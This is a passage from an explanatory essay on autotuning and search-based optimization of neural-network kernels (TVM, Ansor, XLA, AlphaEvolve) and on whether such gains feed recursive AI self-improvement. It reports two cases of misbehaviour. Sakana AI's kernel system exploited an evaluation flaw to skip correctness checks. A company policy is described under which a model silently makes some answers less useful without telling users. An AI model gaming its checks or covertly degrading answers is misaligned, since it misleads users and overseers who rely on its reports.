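Neither team used FFTW's code. Mathieu and colleagues wrote their own transforms for GPUs, because NVIDIA's cuFFT library suited a few large transforms better than thousands of small ones. The Facebook team used cuFFT first and then wrote a replacement, fbfft, that was more than 1.5 times as fast at the sizes they needed. NVIDIA did model cuFFT's programming interface on FFTW's, a weaker connection than shared code.

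The Facebook team's first version also had a small autotuner, which timed a few dozen strategies for each problem size and saved the fastest. Among other things, it varied the padding. Mathieu and colleagues had to enlarge a 34-pixel image to 64 pixels, the next power of two, but the autotuner could try any size whose only prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7, such as 35 or 36.

Newer networks then moved to small filters. Of the 12 different convolution shapes in ResNet-18, a widely used image network, one has 7 × 7 filters, seven have 3 × 3 and four have 1 × 1. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains that this shift favored Winograd's method, which suits small filters better than Fourier transforms do. Winograd's method needs 16 multiplications instead of 36 to compute a 2 × 2 block of outputs with a 3 × 3 filter, but it requires some extra additions.

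### TVM and Halide's split

Libraries such as cuDNN cover common operations on common hardware. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer, or wants to run a network on a phone, may find no fast kernels available. In *TVM*, Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018) proposed generating the kernels instead. Their compiler takes a network from a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch and produces code for a particular processor.

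TVM first looks for operations it can fuse, such as a convolution and a following step that sets negative numbers to zero. Fusion made operations 1.2 to 2 times as fast in TVM's tests. A library would need a separate handwritten kernel for every useful combination, and each new data type or processor multiplies the number of combinations.

To generate this code, TVM's developers adopted Halide's separation of an algorithm from its schedule. They also reused some of Halide's scheduling commands and its data structure for representing loops, and they added commands for hardware that Halide had not been designed for.

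One of the new commands replaces a block of loops with a single hardware instruction. In the paper's example, a schedule splits a multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices into 8 × 8 blocks. That leaves 128 × 128 × 128 small products, and a neural-network chip can compute each with one matrix instruction. Another command overlaps memory transfers with arithmetic. On an experimental chip running ResNet, it raised peak use of the arithmetic units from 70% to 88%.

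### How AutoTVM searches billions of schedules

Choosing a schedule by hand for every operation and processor would have brought back the work TVM was meant to save. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018) therefore built AutoTVM, the search component, which they describe in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) They cite ATLAS and FFTW as earlier uses of automatic tuning, but argue that finding a fast schedule by timing alone would take too many trials, since one GPU operation can have billions of schedules.

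AutoTVM starts from a template, in which a programmer has marked the choices that may vary, and repeats four steps:

1. A cost model predicts how candidate schedules will rank.
2. A random search follows those predictions. It runs 128 chains of small changes, each up to 500 steps long, and usually rejects a change that raises the predicted cost.
3. The system times a batch of 64 schedules on the actual hardware. Most come from the search, and about 5% are random so that it keeps exploring.
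4. It retrains the cost model on all the timings so far.

The search can therefore consider up to 64,000 steps per round while timing only 64 programs. The default model, a collection of decision trees, takes 0.67 milliseconds per prediction. It uses features of the loops, such as how much memory each one accesses and how often the program reuses data.

Like Halide's cost model, this one only has to rank programs correctly. For programs i and j with measured times c_i and c_j and predicted scores p_i and p_j, training lowers

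log(1 + exp(−sign(c_i − c_j) × (p_i − p_j)))

Suppose program i is slower than program j, so the sign is +1. If the model scores program i higher by 2, which is the right order, the penalty is about 0.13. If the model scores program i lower by 2, the penalty is about 2.13.

For convolutions from ResNet-18, search guided by the learned model found code about twice as fast as random search did. Reusing timings from earlier operations made the search itself 2 to 10 times as fast. This reuse matters for neural networks because they contain many similar layers, whereas ATLAS had one main kernel to tune on each machine.

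On an NVIDIA Titan X, TVM ran complete networks 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as MXNet and TensorFlow, which relied mainly on NVIDIA's libraries. The largest speedup was for a game-playing network with unusual 4 × 4 convolutions, which cuDNN didn't handle well. On a mobile GPU, TVM was 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the manufacturer's library. All of these tests measured inference, and the speedups came from fusion as well as search.

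### Ansor's wider search

Someone who understood both the operation and the hardware had to write each AutoTVM template, and by 2020 TVM's code contained more than 15,000 lines of templates. In *Ansor*, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2020) set out to eliminate them. Halide's 2019 autoscheduler already worked without templates, but at each decision it kept only the partial schedules that its cost model rated most promising. Zheng, Jia and colleagues found that this kind of cost model was unreliable at judging partial schedules.

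A cost model learns from complete programs, because only those can run. One model trained on 20,000 complete programs was barely better than chance at predicting which of two programs with few decisions made would end up faster. A beam search, which discards low-ranked programs before they are complete, can therefore discard one that would have become excellent. The model's accuracy rose quickly as the programs neared completion. In another test, a model correctly ranked 85% of pairs of complete programs for ResNet-50.

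Ansor compares only complete programs. It first applies a few general rules to generate rough loop structures, called sketches. One rule adds several levels of tiling to any operation that reuses data, and another fuses such an operation with the step that follows. Ansor then fills in block sizes and other details at random, so every program in the space has some chance of being selected. An evolutionary search changes and combines the better programs, using a learned cost model to rank thousands of candidates within seconds.

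Ansor also divides its search time among the parts of a network. It repeatedly estimates which part offers the largest improvement to the total running time, and moves on when further search stops helping.

The headline results are the largest speedups for whole networks, measured against the fastest competing software available on each processor. The competitors included PyTorch, TensorFlow, NVIDIA's TensorRT, TensorFlow Lite and AutoTVM.

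| Hardware | Largest speedup over the best alternative |
| --- | --- |
| Intel server processor | 3.8 |
| ARM processor in a Raspberry Pi | 2.6 |
| NVIDIA V100 GPU | 1.7 |

On some networks Ansor only matched the best alternative. Its biggest gain was on an image generator whose convolutions multiply many numbers by zero, which the compiler can avoid if the loops are structured correctly. When Zheng and colleagues restricted Ansor to a search space similar to that of the templates, performance dropped sharply, so the best programs must have been outside that space. Ansor also took less time to find programs as fast as AutoTVM's. For ResNet-50 on the Intel processor, it took 4,540 seconds instead of 39,250, and for the language model BERT, 266 instead of 12,007.

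These were also inference tests. A full search still took several hours per network. The developers considered this acceptable because a company does it once, before deployment, but it is too long for a researcher who changes a network several times a day.

Steiner, Cummins and colleagues (2021) took a different approach to partial schedules in *Value Learning for Throughput Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*. They built on Halide and trained a network to predict the best running time still achievable from a partial schedule, rather than the running time of the partial schedule itself. With good predictions, the program can take the best option at each stage. If there are 100 stages with 300,000 options each, it evaluates 30 million candidates instead of 300,000^100 combinations. The method produced code 2.6 times as fast as Halide's autoscheduler and 1.5 times as fast as TVM, and its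 search took seconds instead of hours. The paper describes ATLAS, FFTW, Halide, TVM and Ansor as a single line of related work.

### XLA and the move into training

Training was harder to tune than inference. Phothilimthana, Sabne and colleagues point out in *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* (2021) that earlier studies had mostly looked at inference, and that the graph of operations for training can be up to 100 times as large. For one image network with about 40,000 operations, there were 2^40,000 ways to choose which to fuse. Earlier systems usually cut a network into small parts and tuned each separately, but the boundaries between parts can greatly affect speed. In Google's XLA compiler, forbidding fusion across layers made 150 networks 32% slower on average.

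The autotuner XTAT works on whole graphs for Google's TPUs. It can change how the program lays out arrays in memory, which operations it fuses, and its tile sizes. These choices interact because a new memory layout may add or remove a copying step, and fusion decisions made for the old graph then no longer fit the new one. XTAT keeps the decisions for the parts that haven't changed and fills in the rest from the best results so far or from the compiler's defaults. On 150 networks, covering both training and inference, the speedup averaged 5% and reached a factor of 2.4, compared with a compiler that Google's engineers had already optimized heavily.

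Google also tuned individual kernels. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) describes a neural network that picks ten promising tile sizes per kernel. The system then times those ten on a TPU. According to *TpuGraphs* (2023), this kind of preselection cut search time by a factor of about 20. Google ran the tile-size tuner daily on its most heavily used kernels and saved about 2% of all its TPU computing time. Tuning whole graphs gave a 10 to 20% speedup on some leading models that served users.

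*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google extended XTAT to most of its training. The system records which computations use the most TPU time, spends 12 hours a day tuning thousands of graphs and tens of thousands of kernels, and stores the best settings for the compiler to look up. Users' programs still compile quickly because the search happens elsewhere.

A training job may occupy more than 1,000 chips, too many to reserve for testing settings. The system therefore removes the communication between chips from the program, runs the rest on one chip, and adds a predicted communication time. The average error ranged from 2% to 4.8% across four types of chip.

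The average speedup was 5 to 15% for whole graphs and 10 to 25% for individual kernels. Even so, tuning graphs accounted for about 80% of the chips saved, because a kernel takes up only part of a program's running time. The settings that helped most were often broad ones, such as the choice of cost model XLA uses to decide on fusion. Tuning each operation's fusion or layout separately was more complicated and usually did worse.

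The system tunes workloads that account for about 70% of the time Google's TPUs spend on training each day, though not every job uses the settings found for it. Users opt out for another 20% of training, mainly because they worry about numerical errors. A new tile size changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The effect is small, but some networks amplify it. In one case, a single tile change reduced accuracy by 2%, and four such changes together reduced it by 20%. The tuner compares the outputs of old and new settings, but this check can miss problems that depend on particular data and appear only in a real training run.

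TVM and Ansor had been tested on inference, so Cano and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that search methods spread to training. They cite Halide's schedulers, TVM and Ansor among the work that established these methods.

### Superoptimizing the graph: TASO and Mirage

Superoptimization reached neural-network software by a separate route, partly through the same people. Alex Aiken, who worked on STOKE, also helped develop TASO, which Zhihao Jia and colleagues presented in 2019. TASO enumerates small graphs of up to four neural-network operations, runs them on random inputs, and looks for pairs that produce the same output. A theorem prover then checks each pair against a list of basic properties of the operations. Bansal and Aiken had used much the same procedure for machine instructions. A compiler can use the verified pairs to rewrite a network, replacing one graph with its equivalent.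 In inference tests, networks optimized by TASO ran up to 2.8 times as fast as they did in existing frameworks.

TASO rearranges operations but leaves their kernels to other software. Mirage, a later system from a group that again included Jia, also searches inside the kernels, down to the work of individual GPU threads, so it can find fused kernels that no library contains. It checks programs with random tests rather than a full proof, using a form of arithmetic that makes the chance of accepting a wrong program very small. In 2024, its developers reported inference speedups of up to 3.5 times.

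### Autotuning in Triton and PyTorch

Many programmers now use autotuning through ordinary development tools. Triton, a language for GPU kernels that Philippe Tillet and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a programmer list several block sizes and thread settings. When the kernel first runs on a given input size, Triton times each option and then reuses the fastest. ATLAS did a similar search at installation, but a person writes Triton's list, which is usually short.

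PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, has included a compiler since 2023 that generates Triton kernels for both training and inference. In its most thorough mode, the compiler times alternative kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. Its developers reported average speedups of 1.41× for training and 2.27× for inference over ordinary PyTorch on an NVIDIA A100. Those figures cover the whole compiler, including fusion, so they don't isolate the contribution of search.

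### Language models that write kernels

Since 2025, the candidate programs have increasingly come from language models. These systems still generate, check and time programs, but unlike narrow search systems, they use general models that can also write essays, answer questions and program almost anything else.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, combines Gemini models with an evolutionary search. One of its tasks was to write a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, much the same decision that ATLAS makes about its blocks. DeepMind reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel would have taken about 5% of training time beforehand. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by about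 32%.

Results from early independent tests were less impressive. KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford researchers, tests models on writing GPU kernels to replace PyTorch code. When it appeared in February 2025, the best models produced correct code that matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of tasks. Those models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how well current models perform.

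A more flexible generator also requires a more reliable checker. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system for writing GPU kernels and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

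Anthropic tests its Claude models on a related task, speeding up code that trains a small language model. In June 2026 the company reported that the average speedup in this test, which it ran itself, had risen from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The speedup is measured against the supplied starting code, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Code for large training runs has already had much of this kind of waste removed.

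## Whether faster code in general must also make AI faster

Engineers built Halide for photographs and STOKE for short x86 programs. Within a few years, other engineers were using similar methods on neural networks. This history suggests a general argument:

1. The routines most worth speeding up are the ones that many programs share.
2. AI training and inference use those same routines.
3. People publish faster versions, and others copy them.
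4. So any system that speeds up computing also speeds up AI.

The first two steps do not establish how much AI gains, because a routine can run in millions of programs and still take up a tiny part of a training run. The third step covers both copying the finished code (direct spillover) and copying the technique that found it (method spillover).

### How much of AI's running time the shared routines take

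Sorting matters little to AI, although almost every kind of software sorts data. AlphaDev's code reduced the time for large sorts by 1.7% on one processor. If an AI workload spent 5% of its time on such sorts, the total saving by Amdahl's law would be 0.05 × 1.7% = 0.085%. On a 90-day training run, that would be less than two hours.

Matrix multiplication takes a much larger share. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) timed the operations in training Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on eight AMD GPUs. The forward and backward passes, which compute the model's output and then the corrections to its parameters, made up nearly all of each training step, and matrix multiplication took about 60% of their time. Attention's share grew with the length of the text, because its work grows with the square of that length.

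On larger systems, matrix multiplication can take a much smaller share of the time. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured a training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. Communication between chips took 52.2% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Matrix multiplication took 33.3% of the rest, or about 16% of the total. A general matrix library would also not speed up the largest single operation, the backward pass of DeepSeek's own form of attention.

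The table applies two speedups to these shares, AlphaDev's 1.7% and a 20% reduction in the routine's running time.

| Routine and workload | Share of running time | Total saving if the routine takes 1.7% less time | Total saving if it takes 20% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, assumed share | 5% | 0.085% | 1% |
| Matrix multiplication, DeepSeek-V4-Pro before tuning | 16% | 0.27% | 3.2% |
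| Matrix multiplication, Llama 3 8B | 60% | 1.0% | 12% |

Neither set of measurements lists sorting among the main operations, so even 5% is probably too high.

Each operation's share of training time also changes as engineers tune the rest of the system. The Shenzhen team made training 2.93 times as fast by raising the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that it used from 11.67% to 34.22%. If the matrix products took as long as before, their share of training time would have risen from 16% to almost half. Any later improvement to matrix multiplication would then save a larger fraction of that time.

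Inference depends even more on a few kernels. According to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), the five slowest kernels take more than 90% of the time a language model spends reading a prompt and more than 85% of the time it spends writing the answer. Matrix multiplication dominates in both phases. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) reports that most models share a small set of GPU kernels, mainly for matrix multiplication, attention, the expert layers that some models use, and choosing the next word. Choosing the next word can involve finding the most probable words in a long list, which resembles sorting, but the GPU uses its own code for this rather than libc++'s sort.

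The second step of the argument therefore holds for matrix multiplication and a few other kernels, but not for most of what the earlier systems sped up, including VarInt decoding and Halide's camera software.

### Whether the code or the method crosses over

Publishing a fast kernel helps only people whose hardware can run it well. The programmer salykova published a matrix multiplication in C that is faster than OpenBLAS on many matrix sizes. It runs on a wide range of x86 processors, but salykova warns that on any except three recent generations of AMD processor, it may not reach top speed until users adjust the block sizes, kernel and number of threads. Moving code from an ordinary processor to an AI chip usually means rewriting it.

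The Shenzhen team faced this problem even though many fast GPU kernels were already public. A kernel for an Ascend chip has two parts, one that runs on the chip and another that runs on the main processor and plans the work. Programmers have also published far less code for these chips than for NVIDIA's. The team therefore built AuraKernel, a language-model agent that tunes kernels in three stages:

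1. It works out what limits the kernel's speed, and a mathematical solver picks promising block sizes.
2. It changes the code, compiles it, checks the results and measures the speed. If an idea fails, it can go back to an earlier version and try another.
3. It records what worked as a reusable "skill" for later kernels.

ATLAS also chose block sizes and timed the results, and that method was still useful almost 30 years later. There was no direct spillover, because no ATLAS code could have run on these chips. Only part of the 2.93-fold speedup can count as method spillover, because the rest came from dividing the work differently among the chips and from hand-designed kernels that combine several operations.

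Hardware differences limit the reuse of optimized code much more than the reuse of search methods. Engineers have to set up a new search for each kind of chip, but they can reuse the approach.

### How much hand tuning would have achieved anyway

Not every gain from a search counts as a gain for AI, because experts might have written equally fast code. Handwritten libraries soon overtook ATLAS. Most of the speedup in libc++'s short sorts came from branchless code, which programmers already knew how to write.

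AI companies also have good reason to pay for hand tuning. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Interviews with two of the most active contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. METR considers this figure very uncertain, and it includes changes to the training method as well as faster code. But even at 100 times that cost, a 1% speedup in a company's own software would pay for itself on a single $100 million training run.

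Experts can tune only a limited number of programs, though. Even after Google's engineers had heavily optimized the XLA compiler, CATWILD's automated search found worthwhile speedups. Hand tuning would probably have produced most of the gain in the few kernels that everyone uses, but much less in the thousands of others that no expert has time to examine.

### Choosing the problems and withholding the method

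The operator of a narrow search system decides what it works on. AlphaDev could not have tuned a GPU's matrix kernel unless its designers had built a new game for that task. Someone who wanted faster databases but not faster AI could leave AI kernels out of the search.

General language models are harder to restrict, because the operator has to recognize unwanted requests among all the others. Anthropic announced such a restriction for its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, out of concern about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. In the passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it would make some answers less useful without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison thought recursive self-improvement still sounded like science fiction, and he objected to a model that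 "silently corrupts its replies" about subjects such as the design of AI chips.

An operator can also release the code and keep the method private. DeepMind did this with AlphaDev's sorting routines for more than a year. But Ullrich and Hack later found equally short routines with a classical search, so keeping AlphaDev secret would not have stopped others from finding such code.

Once a method is public, its inventors no longer control where others apply it. TVM's developers could adapt Halide's design to neural networks without the help of Halide's inventors. A policy of never applying Halide to AI would have bound only the people who accepted it.

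This doesn't make Halide's developers responsible for everything TVM achieved. AI companies had strong reasons to develop autotuners, and NVIDIA was apparently autotuning its matrix library by 2014. Without Halide, TVM's designers might have needed longer or settled on a clumsier design. If Halide's developers had held back, they would have delayed AI only as much as those setbacks to TVM did, and nobody has measured that delay.

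### A compiler that compiles itself

The savings above are all one-time gains. They would matter far more if they compounded, with each faster program helping to find the next. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of an optimizing compiler to explain why such gains need not compound.

Suppose a compiler translates its own source code, and the new copy does the same job in less time. If the new copy then translates the source again, it produces the same instructions as before, because the optimization changed only the compiler's speed. The developers of gcc test for this by building the compiler three times in a row and checking that the second and third copies match.

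Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares this to buying a single bond and spending the interest. The buyer's income rises once and then stays the same. For it to compound, the buyer would have to keep reinvesting the interest.

A compiler that searches until it runs out of time could do slightly better, since a faster copy would get through more of the search. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and each later round adds a fifth of the previous gain:

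20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 25%

Even this assumes the search always has something left to find. A faster AlphaDev would find its 17-instruction sort of three numbers sooner, but could not make it any shorter.

Yudkowsky also suggested testing for a stronger loop by artificially improving the output and seeing how much sooner the next improvement arrives. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten that doubling time by only about a month, because the speed of their computers wasn't what held them back.

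If the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half. Without physical limits, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and meant it only as an illustration.

One commenter objected that real chip design already depends on fast computers, because engineers have to simulate their designs. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could probably manage with clusters of older machines. In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that a loop in which each improvement helps the next need not produce accelerating growth, and that Yudkowsky's example left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models.

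### Where software still has room to improve

How long one-time gains can continue depends on how much waste is left. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that transistors can't get much smaller and that the best remaining source of speed is better software, algorithms and hardware architecture.

Schardl, one of the co-authors, gives an extreme example in the MIT lecture on matrix multiplication. A plain Python program took about 21,000 seconds, or almost six hours, to multiply the two matrices that the hand-tuned C program multiplied in 0.39 seconds, more than 50,000 times as fast. By Schardl's figures, the C program ran at about 42% of the processor's theoretical peak, so even perfect code for the same calculation could be only about 2.4 times as fast as the C program.

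AI training is much closer to the tuned C program than to the Python one. Researchers write their networks in Python, but tuned kernels do nearly all the arithmetic. The public recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro already used 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed before the Shenzhen team improved it. After the team's work, further tuning could make training at most 2.9 times faster.

The largest gains from a system for speeding up software in general would therefore come from ordinary, inefficient programs, most of which play little part in AI. These gains would also be hard to predict. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes future gains from software, algorithms and hardware as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

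### Systems that learn

Language models that write kernels are more like Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers than like a compiler. They run on the chips whose code they are improving, so a faster inference kernel lets them try more candidates per hour. A compiler applied to itself gains only speed, but language models can also become more capable. When faster code shortens training, a company can use the time saved to train a better model, which may find improvements that the previous one missed.

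Companies increasingly use such models in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to using chatbots for short snippets, and then agents that can write whole files. The company warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, provide the kind of growth model that Hanson found missing. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. In the simplest version that they fit to data, this happens if

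return to research × research gained per capability point × capability points gained from efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given capability. The capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score.

They set the first term to 1, assuming that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. They set the last term to 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must make research about 15% more productive.

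Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At this rate, doubling training efficiency would make research about 1.5 times as productive, but sustained acceleration would require research productivity to double.

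AlphaEvolve's new tiling rule for one kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If Google used the saved time to train a better model, then by the same figures the model would gain about 0.065 points and research would become about 0.6% more productive.

Both the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, as one study of the early stage of training found. They also list an estimate by Ho of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole training process. If research inputs still tripled each year, Ho's figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely to be too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would lower the estimate to about 4% per point, below either threshold.

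The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect each additional capability point now adds more to research than earlier points did.

### Why kernels alone would not sustain the growth

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one part of the training process, and they call the result a "growth spurt". If two parts each use half of the computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training becomes only twice as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

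Kernels are also close to a fixed limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Faster kernels alone could not have achieved that. A narrow system can search for a faster way to do a given calculation, but it can't change which calculation is used to train the network.

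Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents that optimize algorithms to robots that help pick apples, where the low-hanging fruit is picked first. The contest that METR studied fits this model so far. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version of the training program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small improvements.

Faster kernels do take effect quickly, which is an advantage in a feedback loop. A company can use a faster kernel in its next experiment, whereas a better chip design must be manufactured first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay before an improvement speeds up research as one of three quantities that determine how the loop behaves, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress.

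Much of the benefit would go to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a shortage of computing for experiments limits AI research, as some economists suspect, faster kernels would ease that shortage directly. AI researchers would then gain more from faster code than Yudkowsky expected Intel's engineers to gain from faster computers.

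According to a summary of the 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a process that improves itself either to stall or to take off, and thought anything in between extremely unlikely. The estimates so far point to something in between, with feedback strong enough to speed up research noticeably but probably too weak to sustain itself, though that could change. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the growth model list several bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early, including shortages of data and computing. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would require figures that AI companies have not published, such as how much of their research spending goes to running AI models.
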